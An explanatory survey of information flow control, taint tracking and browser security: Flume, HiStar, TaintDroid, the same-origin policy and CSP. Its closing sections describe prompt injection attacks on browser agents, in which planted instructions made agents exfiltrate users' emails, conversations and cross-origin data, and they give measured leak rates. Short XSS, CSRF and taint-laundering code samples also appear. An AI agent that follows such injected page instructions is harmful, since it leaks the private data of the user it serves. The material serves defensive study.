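### Tags and privileges in Flume

Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, describe Flume as an addition to Linux. Its labels are sets of *tags*. A tag is an arbitrary token with no built-in meaning, so Bob might use a tag *b* for his private data. Each process *p* has two sets:

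- *S*(*p*), for secrecy. If *b* is in this set, *p* may have seen Bob's private data.
- *I*(*p*), for integrity. If a tag *v* is in this set, someone with authority over *v* has vouched for every input to *p*.

Files have the same two sets, which never change after a process creates the file.

Each tag *t* comes with two privileges. A process with *t*⁺ may add *t* to its own labels, and a process with *t*⁻ may remove it. For a secrecy tag, *t*⁻ is the power to declassify. For an integrity tag, *t*⁺ is the power to endorse. Any process can create a tag, and it then holds both privileges. It can pass them to any process it can send messages to. When it creates the tag, it can also give one of the privileges to every process on the system, which produces three common policies:

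| Policy | Everyone gets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export protection | *t*⁺ | Any program may read the data, but only chosen programs may release it |
| Read protection | Neither | Only chosen programs may read the data or release it |
| Integrity protection | *t*⁻ | Any program may give up the tag, but only chosen programs may vouch for data |

With export protection, Bob can let a text editor he has never inspected open his secret files. The editor adds the tag *b* to its label, reads the files and can't remove the tag afterwards.

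### Which messages are safe?

For processes without special privileges, Flume uses the Bell-LaPadula rule: *p* may send to *q* only if every tag in *S*(*p*) is also in *S*(*q*). A process that can both add and remove a tag could get around this legitimately. It could remove the tag, send the message and put the tag back. Flume saves it the trouble. Let *D*(*p*) be the set of tags for which *p* has both privileges. A message from *p* to *q* is safe for secrecy if

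*S*(*p*) − *D*(*p*) ⊆ *S*(*q*) ∪ *D*(*q*).

The left side is the smallest label the sender could temporarily adopt, and the right side is the largest label the receiver could. The integrity rule runs the other way, and a message must satisfy both:

*I*(*q*) − *D*(*q*) ⊆ *I*(*p*) ∪ *D*(*p*).

Flume treats everything outside its control, such as the network or a printer, as a process with two empty labels and only the privileges that every process has.

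Suppose a wiki holds private pages for Alice and Bob. The tag *a* protects Alice's pages from export, and *b* protects Bob's. When Alice asks for a page, a small trusted launcher starts a new copy of the wiki software with the secrecy label {*a*} and no privileges of its own. The launcher has the same label but also holds *a*⁻. Since every process has *a*⁺, the launcher has both privileges for *a*.

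| Sender | Receiver | *S*(*p*) − *D*(*p*) | *S*(*q*) ∪ *D*(*q*) | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's page | Alice's wiki process | {*a*} | {*a*} | Yes |
| Bob's page | Alice's wiki process | {*b*} | {*a*} | No |
| Alice's wiki process | Network | {*a*} | {} | No |
| Alice's wiki process | Alice's launcher | {*a*} | {*a*} | Yes |
| Alice's launcher | Network | {} | {} | Yes |
| Alice's wiki process, after adding *b* | Alice's launcher | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*} | No |

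The last row covers a wiki process that a bug or an attacker has caused to try to leak Bob's page to Alice. Everyone has *b*⁺, so the process may add *b* to its label and read the page. It can then no longer send anything to Alice's launcher, its only route to her browser.

*D* must include only tags for which a process has both privileges. If *b*⁺ were enough, *b* would belong to *D* for every process, including the one representing the network, and any program could send Bob's pages directly to the network.

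The rule on its own would declassify everything a privileged process sends, including data it sends by accident. Flume therefore gives each open file or connection its own label, called an *endpoint*, and a privileged process must mark the endpoints through which it intends to release data. Endpoints also stop a program from opening a network connection and then reading a secret. While the connection is open, the process can't take on a secrecy tag unless it has the power to remove that tag.

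### Moving a real wiki to Flume

Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python. The original program checked read permission in 41 places across 22 modules, and write permission in another 19 places. Forgetting one check could expose a page, and public records listed at least five recent bugs of this kind. The Flume version, FlumeWiki, moves these decisions into a launcher of about 1,000 lines. The team also changed about 1,000 lines of the wiki and left the web server and the Python interpreter unchanged.

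FlumeWiki inherited two of the five bugs. The team confirmed that the wiki code still misbehaved but that Flume kept it from revealing private pages. The port also exposed an undocumented flaw in the original wiki, which let Bob learn that a page called `ReasonsToFireBob` existed by trying to create it and being refused.

Integrity labels protect users from faulty plug-ins. Every file in the basic distribution carries an integrity tag, and the launcher normally starts the wiki process with that tag. The process then can't load a plug-in that lacks the tag. If the process drops the tag to load the plug-in, the launcher can't accept the resulting page.

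Flume's reference monitor runs as an ordinary program on Linux. A small kernel module stops confined processes from making most system calls directly, so they have to go through the monitor. This design adds about 21,500 lines of trusted code, and Linux remains in the trusted computing base. A Linux bug that gives an attacker administrator powers defeats all of Flume's guarantees.

Flume is also slow. FlumeWiki handled 18.8 page reads a second, 43% fewer than the original's 33.2. Writes fell by 34%, from 16.9 to 11.1 a second. Serving one page took 753 system calls through the monitor, mostly because Python opens so many files as it starts. Most file operations took between 4 and 35 times as long as on plain Linux. The slowdown comes largely from placing the monitor outside the kernel, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the flow rules themselves slow programs down.

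### Floating labels and event processes in Asbestos

Asbestos is a new operating system with flow control built into the kernel. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, give each process a *send label*, which records what it has seen, and a *receive label*, which limits what it will accept. The kernel delivers a message from *P* to *Q* only if

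send(*P*) ⊑ receive(*Q*),

and on delivery it raises *Q*'s send label to the join:

send(*Q*) becomes send(*Q*) ⊔ send(*P*).

The receiver doesn't have to request the change, so researchers say that its label *floats*. This is convenient for old software that was not written to handle labels. For each category of data, an Asbestos label holds one of five levels instead of just including or omitting a tag. The lowest level, written ⋆, lets a process declassify data in that category, and messages from other processes can't raise it.

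With floating labels, a web server process that handles Alice's request and then Bob's picks up both users' labels and can no longer reply to either. Running a separate process for each user would avoid this, but a busy site might then need many thousands.

*Event processes* are an alternative that uses fewer resources. A server starts up as one normal process and then waits for messages. When a message arrives from a new user, the kernel creates an event process, which has its own labels and starts with the server's memory as it was at startup. The kernel makes private copies only of the memory pages that the event process changes. It saves those pages when the event process finishes and restores them when the same user returns. An event process needs 44 bytes of kernel bookkeeping, compared with at least 320 for an ordinary Asbestos process.

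The Asbestos web server used about one and a half memory pages, or 6 kilobytes, for each stored user session. A test with a trivial application compared it with the Apache web server on Linux. With one stored session, Asbestos served more connections per second than Apache did when Apache started a new process for each request, and a little over half as many as Apache did when it ran the application inside its own processes. With 10,000 sessions, Asbestos served connections at about half the rate of the slower Apache setup. Much of the slowdown came from the trusted parts of the server, whose labels had grown to more than 20,000 entries. The comparison is rough because Apache neither logged users in nor isolated them from each other, and Asbestos was a prototype with an untuned network stack.

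### How a floating label leaks

A label that changes when a message arrives can itself carry information. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, show this with a process *p* that has seen secret data and wants to pass the two bits 01 to an unlabelled process *q*:

1. *q* starts two unlabelled helpers, one for each bit, and assumes for now that both bits are 0.
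2. For each bit that is 0, *p* sends a message to the corresponding helper. Here it sends one to helper 1, whose label rises to secret.
3. Each helper waits for a fixed time. Helper 2 receives nothing, so its label is still empty, and it tells *q* that the second bit is 1.
4. Helper 1 stays silent, and *q* keeps its assumption that the first bit is 0.

*q* now has both bits and is still unlabelled. The kernel labelled every message correctly, but the secret leaked through a message that *p* never sent, just as Denning and Denning's implicit flow leaks information through a statement that never runs. Using more helpers leaks more bits at a time. Krohn and Tromer estimate a rate of kilobits a second on Asbestos, because its event processes are so quick to create.

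Efstathopoulos and colleagues had described a similar leak and considered it inherent in any system that checks changing labels at run time. They hoped to limit it by restricting how fast programs could create processes. Asbestos can also sometimes prevent it with receive labels. For example, each of the web server's workers normally accepts data from only one user, so a message with another user's data never arrives and can't change the worker's label.

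Flume and HiStar close this channel by changing a process's label only when the process requests it. Each helper must therefore decide whether to add the secret tag before it receives anything. If it adds the tag, it can receive from *p* but can't write to *q*; otherwise, it can write to *q* but can't receive from *p*. Either way, its message to *q* can't depend on the secret. Flume also discards forbidden messages without notifying the sender, because an error would reveal something about the receiver's label.

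Krohn and Tromer later proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. The proof shows that Flume's interface can be implemented without this kind of leak. Unlike the seL4 proofs, it does not establish that the code follows the model. It also leaves out the processor, memory and disk.

### A small kernel and an untrusted Unix

Flume reuses Linux and has to trust it, whereas HiStar uses a new kernel small enough to examine. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues built everything from six kinds of kernel object: threads, address spaces, stretches of memory called segments, containers that hold other objects, gates through which one program calls another, and devices. Each object has an Asbestos-style label, and only threads can change their labels after creation.

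A library of about 10,000 lines, outside the kernel, builds Unix files, processes and file descriptors out of the six object types. It runs with only the privileges of the program that uses it, so a bug in its file-handling code endangers only programs that trigger the bug, whereas the same bug in Linux could endanger the whole machine. The kernel has 15,200 lines of C and 150 of assembler. Zeldovich and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 45% less C than the Asbestos kernel. They ported programs including `gcc` and OpenSSH, many with little or no change to the source code.

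The main example is ClamAV, a virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines. The scanner must read private files, and a separate program must use the network to update the list of known viruses. On Linux, a hostile scanner could leave copies of the files where the updater would find them, or signal the files' contents by locking parts of the virus list in a pattern. Blocking all such routes one by one is difficult.

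On the HiStar operating system, a 110-line program called `wrap` creates a new category, *v*, and starts the ClamAV virus scanner with a label marked secret in *v*. Any program the scanner starts has the same restriction. Because the updater, the network and the user's files are unmarked, the scanner can't communicate with the updater or the network by any route the kernel controls, and it can't alter the files. Only `wrap` can remove the mark, and it passes the scanner's verdict to the user. The privacy of the files therefore depends on the kernel and `wrap` rather than on ClamAV, though a scanner could still leak data through a covert channel, such as variations in its processor use.

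A thread on HiStar also has a *clearance*, which limits how far it may raise its own label. The updater's clearance is too low for it to read the private files. This gives the same protection as withholding *t*⁺ in Flume, and it means a hostile updater has no private data to leak through a covert channel.

HiStar has no all-powerful administrator. Whoever runs the machine can limit how much storage each part of the system uses and can delete containers, but does not need the right to read their contents. Zeldovich and colleagues describe the performance of HiStar's Unix environment as acceptable.

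### The price of one label per process

The kernel can't see inside a process, so if a process reads both Alice's and Bob's data, it and everything it writes carry both labels. Programmers have to divide an application so that each process handles only data that can share a label. *From Trusted to Secure* (Hicks, Rueda and colleagues, 2007) observes that many applications "defy simple classification" under rules of this kind.

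In an example from Krohn and colleagues, even arranging a meeting takes two processes and two files, where an ordinary calendar program would use a single process. Bob starts a process with the label {*a*, *b*} and the privilege *b*⁻. The process reads both calendars and finds times when he and Alice are free. It then uses that privilege to remove *b* from its label and writes the times to a file labelled {*a*}. Alice can read this file, but Bob can't, because it reveals something about her calendar. Alice runs a similar process to choose a time and sends her answer in a file labelled {*b*}.

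FlumeWiki's hit counters and search index stopped working because they combined information from different users' requests in shared files, which Flume treated as leaks. The team could have restored them by writing a declassifier for each.

Some component usually still has to handle everyone's data. In the Asbestos web server, one such component is a trusted program in front of the database that can declassify data for every user. It sends each row of a query result to the worker as a separate message with the row owner's label. The kernel delivers only the rows that belong to the worker's user, and the worker can't tell how many others there were. An attacker who took over the trusted program could read the whole database.

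Jif avoids some of this division because it labels individual variables and can limit declassification to one routine, while Flume must give a whole process the power to declassify. But Jif's compiler can't control what other programs do with a file once a Jif program has written it.

*Laminar*, a 2009 paper, combined the two levels. A modified Java virtual machine labels individual objects in memory, and a Linux security module labels files and network connections. Both use the same tags, so a secret keeps its protection when a program reads it from a file into a data structure. Threads in the same process can have different labels.

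To limit the number of checks, Laminar requires programmers to put all code that uses labelled data in marked sections. The rest of the program runs without the full flow checks and fails if it tries to use labelled data. *Practical Fine-Grained Information Flow Control Using Laminar* (Porter, Bond and colleagues, 2014) describes a later version in which these sections are whole methods. A calendar program can read Alice's and Bob's appointments in one such method and pass the chosen time to a declassifier from each of them. Bob's declassifier might check that the result is only a date and doesn't mention his trip to Las Vegas.

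Porter and colleagues added Laminar to four existing applications by changing less than 10% of the code, and the programs ran 5% to 56% slower. They also fixed a covert channel they had found in the 2009 design, which came from the way programs stop when several threads are running. Laminar still can't prevent every leak through timing between threads. It works only for Java programs, and its security depends on the Java virtual machine as well as Linux.

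## What can taint tracking catch, and what does it miss?

*Taint tracking* marks data from chosen *sources*, such as a network connection, as *tainted* and follows it as the program runs. *Propagation rules* determine which results also become tainted. When tainted data reaches a chosen *sink*, such as an operation that runs a command, the tracker reports it or stops the program. A *sanitizer* is a step that removes the taint because it is supposed to make the data safe. Taint tracking can often identify which of a program's inputs affected a particular output, which a kernel that labels whole processes can't do. It also works on existing programs without labels in their code.

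Taint tracking can protect either secrecy, by tainting private data and checking where it leaves, or integrity, by tainting data from outsiders and checking where the program relies on it. But most trackers follow only explicit flows, as Clause, Li and Orso note in *Dytan*, so taint tracking does not guarantee noninterference.

### Perl's taint mode

The scripting language Perl has a taint mode for programs that handle strangers' input. It taints command-line arguments, environment variables and everything the program reads from files. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the taint belongs to the value and not to the variable that holds it. Perl stops the program with a fatal error if a tainted value reaches certain operations, such as `system`, which runs a shell command:

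```perl
my $address = <STDIN>;                  # tainted
system("mail $address < notice.txt");   # fatal error
```

Without this check, a visitor could type an address followed by a semicolon and a second command, and the shell would run both.

Perl's main propagation rule is crude. If an expression uses any tainted value, the whole result is tainted. According to Perl's manual, this is more efficient than having every operator test each argument.

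To use the address, the programmer has to match it against a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes acceptable text:

```perl
if ($address =~ /^([-\@\w.]+)$/) {
  $address = $1;                        # no longer tainted
}
```

The parentheses capture the matching text, and Perl treats captured text as clean. This pattern, from Perl's manual, accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, at signs and dots, none of which should have a special meaning in the shell. The pattern `/(.+)/` would also accept the semicolon and the second command, and Perl would still remove the taint. The manual warns that Perl doesn't check whether a pattern is sensible. Even the manual's pattern protects only the shell, since a mail program might read an address that begins with a hyphen as an option. Perl also removes taint from a value when a program uses it as a key in a lookup table, even if the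 programmer didn't intend this as a check.

Perl makes one exception for branches. In `$result = $tainted ? "yes" : "no"`, the result is clean, although it reveals something about the tainted value. Perl's manual says tainting it would make no sense. That is reasonable if the danger is a visitor who writes shell commands, because the programmer wrote both strings. But the visitor can still choose between them, like the customer whose flag selected what the compiler wrote to the billing file.

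Ruby, another scripting language, had a similar mechanism. Its developers disabled it in version 2.7 and removed it in version 3.2.

### Tracking machine instructions

Perl's interpreter can keep a taint flag with each value because it carries out every operation itself. Programs in C run directly on the processor, so a tracker has to work with machine instructions. TaintCheck, which James Newsome and Dawn Song presented in 2005, did this without needing a program's source code. It ran the program under a tool that added instructions to record which of the program's memory was tainted. When the program copied a value, TaintCheck copied its taint, and when the program added two values, TaintCheck marked the sum as tainted if either value was.

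TaintCheck's main target was the *buffer overflow*. Suppose a server sets aside 100 bytes for a name, and an attacker sends 200. If the server doesn't check the length, the extra bytes overwrite adjacent memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. The attacker can then redirect the server to code of their choice. TaintCheck marked all data from the network as tainted and raised an alarm when the program was about to jump to a tainted address. Programs rarely take jump addresses from network data in normal use, so the alarm was strong evidence of an attack. But a check on jumps alone misses an attack that instead overwrites a variable recording whether a user is an administrator, because the program never jumps to a tainted address.

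Tracking every instruction is slow. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Practical and Effective Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, Brant, Shrestha and colleagues cite one system that made programs run 56 times slower. They say few real systems use taint tracking for security, mainly because it is slow and because it misses flows. Specialised hardware reduces the slowdown, but it is less flexible and has to be built into the processor. Better software also helps. In *Minemu*, Bosman, Slowinska and Bos (2011) describe an emulator designed specifically for taint tracking, which slowed real applications by a factor of only 1.5 to 3.

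### TaintDroid

Android applications in 2010 ran mostly in an interpreter, which reduced the computation needed to track them. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) modified Android to find out what applications did with private data after the user had granted access. The sources included the phone's location, camera, microphone, address book and identifying numbers, and the sink was the network. TaintDroid recorded what kind of data left the phone, which application sent it and where it went, but it didn't block anything.

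Each variable had a 32-bit tag, with one bit for each kind of private data. A value computed from two others got the union of their tags, and a constant cleared the tag. To save time and memory, TaintDroid tracked some data less precisely:

- *Arrays.* Each array had one tag. If an application stored a public value and a private one in the same array, both came out tainted.
- *Messages.* Each message between applications had one tag. With separate tags for the values inside, a dishonest receiver could have lost some of them by unpacking the message as a different type of data.
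- *Files.* Each file had one tag, and everything an application read from the file received it.
- *Native code.* TaintDroid ran the phone's built-in machine-code libraries without tracking them, then estimated the taint of each result. For simple functions, it took the union of the arguments' tags. It did not let applications load machine code of their own.

TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14% and used 4.4% more memory. Taking a picture took 29% longer, partly because of the file tags. A later version of the *TaintDroid* paper reports a 32% slowdown on a processor-heavy benchmark, still far less than instruction-level tracking usually causes.

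Enck and colleagues randomly picked 30 popular applications from 358 that could access the internet and also the phone's location, camera or microphone. They tried each application's functions by hand, which took a little over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections, and the team judged 37 clearly legitimate, such as a request for a map of the user's surroundings. The remaining 68 came from 20 applications. Fifteen applications sent the user's location to advertising servers, and seven sent the phone's unique identifier to their own servers without telling the user. Two sent the phone number and the SIM card's serial number, one of them every time the phone started.

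TaintDroid could detect that location data had left the phone, but people had to decide whether the user had agreed to share it. It was most useful for the four applications that sent locations to an advertising company in a binary format, because searching the network traffic for readable coordinates would have missed these transmissions.

### Finding script injection in browsers

In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a script of their own to run in somebody else's web page, with that page's powers. One variety comes from mistakes in the JavaScript that the page itself runs. Melicher, Das and colleagues (2018) give an example:

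```js
document.write('<a href="' + document.location + '">Link</a>');
```

The source is `document.location`, the page's own address, and the sink is `document.write`, which adds markup to the page. An attacker can send people the page's address with `"></a><script>ATTACK</script>` added after a `#`. If the browser leaves the text after the `#` unencoded, the quotation mark ends the address early in the link that the page writes, and the browser runs the script.

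In *25 Million Flows Later*, Lekies, Stock and Johns (2013) built a taint tracker into Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. They attached one byte to every character of every string. Half of the byte recorded which of 14 sources the character came from, and three more bits recorded which of JavaScript's built-in encoding functions the page had applied to it. Unlike Perl's single flag, the tracker therefore showed exactly which part of a string an attacker controlled and whether the encoding was suitable for the sink.

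A flow from source to sink is not always a vulnerability, so the team generated an attack for each promising flow and ran it. The generator first determined which characters would end the text around the attacker's part of the string, such as the quotation mark and the closing tag in the example. It then added a test script and text to neutralise the rest of the string. The team counted an attack only if the script ran, which ruled out false alarms.

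Lekies and colleagues visited 504,275 pages, starting from the 5,000 most popular websites:

| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Flows from a source to a sensitive sink | 24,474,306 |
| Flows into sinks that can run code directly | 4,948,264 |
| Flows from sources that an attacker can set directly | 1,825,598 |
| Flows without suitable encoding | 313,794 |
| Different attacks to test | 181,238 |
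| Attacks that ran the test script | 69,987 |
| Unique vulnerabilities on the 5,000 sites | 6,167 |

The vulnerabilities affected 480 of the sites, or 9.6%. This is probably an underestimate, because the tracker followed only code that ran during a short visit. The automatic tests also left out data that a page stores and uses later, and the team exploited several such flows by hand.

Some vulnerabilities came from code that looked like a safety measure. One page had code to extract its own host name by matching everything from `www.` to `.com`. Given the address `http://www.example.com/#ATTACK.com`, the match included the attack as well. The programmer presumably assumed that a host name could contain nothing dangerous. Under a rule like Perl's, the pattern match would have removed the taint, so taint tracking would have missed the mistake.

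Other teams have repeated the exercise with new tools. *DEXTERJS* found 777,082 places where pages on the 1,000 most popular sites built code from untrusted data, and confirmed 820 vulnerabilities. *Talking About My Generation* covered the top 100,000 sites and considered only flows from a page's address into its markup. It found 15,710 such flows and exploited 7,199 of them, on 711 domains. The studies count different things, so their totals don't show whether the web has become safer. But all three needed a separate test to separate real vulnerabilities from mere flows. (Many companies instead run static taint analysers, which examine the code without running it.)

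### Too little taint or too much

*Under-tainting* means failing to mark data that depends on a source, and *over-tainting* means marking data that doesn't depend on it, or does so only trivially. A designer can often reduce one only by increasing the other.

Suppose a program converts a tainted letter to upper case by looking it up in a table. The table is clean, so if the tracker copies taint only from the table's contents, the capital letter comes out clean, and a password converted this way loses its taint. TaintDroid therefore also gives the result the taint of the index used for the lookup. At the level of machine instructions, the same rule is called *pointer tainting*, and it taints a value if the program used a tainted address to find it. Software that tries to detect keyloggers, which secretly record what people type, depends on this rule because the system turns keystrokes into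 characters by looking them up in tables.

However, programs use addresses for nearly everything. If taint reaches the *stack pointer*, the register that locates a program's temporary data, pointer tainting soon marks almost everything the program touches. Slowinska and Bos argued in 2009 that pointer tainting inevitably raises false alarms and misses attacks. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of their arguments applied only to analysing malicious software, and that the technique was still promising for protecting honest programs against memory corruption. In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010), Slowinska and Bos held to their view of pointer tainting, but conceded in the subtitle that "we all see the point of tainting" in general.

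TaintDroid also over-tainted data from one source, the SIM card's 15-digit subscriber number. The number begins with country and network codes, which Android uses as ordinary settings. Because each message had only one tag, a country code in a message tainted the whole message, and the taint then spread through the phone. Enck and colleagues had to stop tracking this number for their study, and they reported no false positives from the other sources.

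### Programs that want to evade the tracker

Branches present the same choice, and here the lenient rule gives a hostile program an easy way out. Under a tracker that ignores implicit flows, this function returns an untainted copy of any whole number below 2³²:

```js
function launder(secret) {
  let copy = 0;
  for (let bit = 0; bit < 32; bit++) {
    if ((secret >> bit) & 1) copy += 2 ** bit;
  }
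  return copy;
}
```

The function tests each bit of the secret and, if the bit is set, adds the matching untainted power of two to `copy`. An application could run a location or a phone number through such a function before sending it. Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a truly malicious application could evade TaintDroid this way. Private data can also leave the phone in one message and come back untainted in the server's reply.

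Tainting everything a program assigns inside a tainted branch would catch this function, but not leaks through skipped branches. Returning to the kernel's one label per process would cover those too, but almost every program that uses the network would then trigger an alarm. (A language model forces a similar choice, since it can pass on what it has read without copying any of it.)

Enck and colleagues suggest that laundering might itself reveal a malicious application, since a legitimate one has little need to rebuild a phone number bit by bit. Reviewers could look for such functions by separately analyzing the application's code, but that wouldn't confine a program whose author knows what they are looking for.

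Taint tracking works much better when the program is trustworthy and only its input is malicious. In a buffer overflow or cross-site scripting attack, the attacker can choose the data but can't choose the instructions that process it until the attack succeeds. The advertising code in the 2010 study was not trustworthy in quite this sense, but it made no evident attempt to disguise the locations it sent, perhaps because nobody had been checking. Perl's manual, which SEI quotes, recommends taint mode to programmers who trust their own code, though they still have to write the right pattern for checking input.

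## What does the browser's same-origin policy protect?

The browser's *same-origin policy* treats each website as a separate principal and stops one site's pages from reading another's data, which limits what an injected script can reach in a cross-site scripting attack. Every major browser enforces it, so it is much more widely used than the protections covered earlier. But it mainly controls reading and does little to restrict where a page may send what it has read.

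An *origin* is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a page at `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`. Another page in the same directory has the same origin, but changing `http` to `https`, dropping `www` or using port 8080 gives a different origin.

Suppose a user is logged in to her bank and also opens an attacker's page.

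| What the attacker's page tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the bank's page in another tab or in an embedded frame | Blocked |
| Read the bank's reply to a request | Blocked, unless the bank permits it |
| Submit a form to the bank | Allowed |
| Display an image from the bank | Allowed, but the page can't read its contents |
| Run a script from the bank | Allowed, and the script runs with the attacker's origin |

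Blocking the last three would break much of the web, since sites routinely embed each other's images and scripts. But any request can carry data out. A script with access to a secret can add it to the address of an image, and the browser will send the secret to whichever server the address specifies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application that used the same method. A malicious document planted instructions in the application's long-term memory, and these made it display an invisible image whose address contained the user's conversations.

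### Forged requests

The permission to submit forms leads to *cross-site request forgery*. The attacker's page might contain this:

```html
<form action="https://bank.example/transfer" method="POST">
  <input name="to" value="attacker">
  <input name="amount" value="1000">
</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit()</script>
```

In the classic version of the attack, the browser attaches the cookies that identify the user to her bank, and the bank makes the transfer. The attacker can't read the reply but doesn't need to. The browser is a confused deputy because it attaches cookies according to where the request is going, regardless of who initiated it.

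The bank can prevent this by putting a secret random token in its forms and refusing any transfer without it. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the token. The bank can also mark its cookies so that browsers leave them out of most requests that start on other sites, which Chrome now does by default.

### Permission to read across origins

Some sites want to share data with others. *Cross-origin resource sharing*, or CORS, lets a server name the origins that may read its replies. If a shop's page wants to cancel an order through a separate server, the browser first sends that server a *preflight* request:

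```
OPTIONS /orders/7
Origin: https://shop.example
Access-Control-Request-Method: DELETE
```

The server might answer:

```
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://shop.example
Access-Control-Allow-Methods: DELETE
```

The browser sends the `DELETE` request only after that. The reply must also name the shop's origin, or the page can't read it. Browsers skip the preflight for requests that an ordinary form could send, so CORS does not stop the forged transfer. It also doesn't restrict what the shop's page does with the data afterwards.

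### Injected scripts

A script runs with the origin of the page that includes it, even if the script was loaded from elsewhere, so the same-origin policy treats an attacker's injected script the same as the site's own code.

*Content Security Policy* (CSP) lets a site specify which scripts the browser may run. Sites at first did this by listing the servers they trusted. For *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google searched an index of about 100 billion pages and found 26,011 distinct policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts. Of the policies meant to restrict scripts, 94.68% were ineffective, often because a trusted server also hosted something an attacker could use, such as a service that returns a script containing text chosen by the requester. Fourteen of the 15 servers that sites most often trusted for scripts had this kind of weakness.

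Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended *nonces* instead. The server generates a fresh random value for each page, sends it in the policy and repeats it on every script tag it intends to include:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-8IBTHwOdqNK'
<script nonce="8IBTHwOdqNK"> ... </script>
```

An attacker who injects a script tag can't predict the value, so the browser ignores the tag. The HTTP Archive, a project that surveys millions of sites, found some form of CSP on a little under a fifth of them in 2024. Many of those sites use CSP only for other purposes, such as controlling who may put their pages in a frame, so fewer are protected against injected scripts.

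A nonce shows that the site meant to include a script, but not that the script handles its input safely. *Trusted Types* deals with scripts that pass an attacker's text to a dangerous operation. With the feature switched on, the browser refuses ordinary text at those operations and accepts only values that have passed through a function the site has approved:

```js
const policy = trustedTypes.createPolicy("comments", {
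  createHTML: text => sanitize(text)
});
box.innerHTML = text;                     // error
box.innerHTML = policy.createHTML(text);  // accepted
```

This needs no taint tracking, because the browser treats all plain text as untrusted, including text the programmer wrote. Reviewers can focus on the approved functions, but a carelessly written one still lets an attack through, as a careless pattern does in Perl.

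### One process for each site

Browsers used to run pages from different sites in the same operating-system process and relied on their own code to keep the pages apart. Spectre, a timing attack disclosed in 2018, let a script infer the contents of its process's memory, so that code was no longer enough. *Site isolation* gives each site its own process. A site is usually broader than an origin, since `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` belong to the same site.

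Chrome introduced site isolation for nearly all desktop users in 2018. In a 2019 paper, Chrome's engineers reported that the change increased memory use by roughly a tenth. They also had to rebuild some ordinary features. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that even searching for a word on a page needed a new design, because the page's frames might now be in several processes.

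### COWL

None of these repairs controls what a page does with data it was allowed to read. COWL, which Stefan, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2014, would have added that control with labels. Suppose a page uses another company's code to check the strength of a password. The page labels the password with its own origin and passes it to the checker, which runs in a separate browser context. The checker can download a list of common passwords before it opens the labelled password, but afterwards the browser lets it communicate only with the page's origin. If the checker then opened data from a second origin, it could not send anything to either origin.

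COWL labels whole contexts, much as Flume labels whole processes, so the browser doesn't have to track values through JavaScript code. The World Wide Web Consortium published a working draft of COWL in 2015, but it never became a standard, and no major browser adopted it.

### One agent, many origins

A browser agent reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, usually on sites where she is already logged in. As with the mail assistant, everything it reads can end up in the same input. If the agent reads the balance on the bank's page and types it into a form on another site, the same-origin policy doesn't block this, because no script has crossed between origins and the browser treats the agent's typing as the user's.

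*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on OpenAI's Operator agent. A user asked the agent to investigate a public issue on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The issue contained instructions for the agent to look up the user's private email address on Hacker News, a discussion site where she was logged in, and send it to the attacker.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. Four of the agents could read frames from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. In Atlas, a page could steal the contents of a frame embedded in it, and a malicious frame, such as an advertisement, could steal from the page around it. The user only had to ask for a summary. The agent included the other origin's text in the summary and, following instructions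 on the page, typed it into a form that submitted itself.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find working injections for the other three, whose models refused simple instructions from a page. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. But if isolation between origins depends on the model refusing such instructions, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in any page or frame, which would make a successful injection especially damaging.

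An agent's memory can carry data between origins too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that shows a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the site as fake but still repeat the number weeks later, when the user asks how to call her bank.

Wang and colleagues measured how often such leaks happen. Their agents handled private data on one page, then visited a second page containing an injected instruction to copy the data there. With BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and the model GPT-5.4, hand-written instructions succeeded in 3% of runs when the target was a Reddit page and the data came from a personnel system. When the target was a Google Form, they succeeded in every run for most kinds of data. Automatically refined instructions raised the lowest rate to 31%. The results for ChatGPT Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. Nearly all the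 pages were synthetic, so these figures aren't estimates of the danger of ordinary browsing.

Leaks also happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame with another site's private data, and the user asked BrowserOS to put a summary in a text box on the page, it copied the private data into the box every time. Without injected instructions, it did not leak data between pages it visited one after the other.

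### Limiting an agent to certain origins

Google announced a partial remedy for Chrome in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes *Agent Origin Sets*, which divide the web into three groups for each task:

- *Read-only origins*, whose content the agent may see.
- *Read-writable origins*, where it may also click and type.
- Everything else, which Chrome keeps from the model, including frames inside a page that it can see.

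An agent collecting a recipe's ingredients might read the recipe site but write only to a grocery shop's site. A separate gating function checks whether each origin is relevant to the task. It doesn't receive page content, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. Chrome also allows the model to use URLs it generates only if they are known public ones, because a URL can leak private data. The user must approve purchases and certain other actions.

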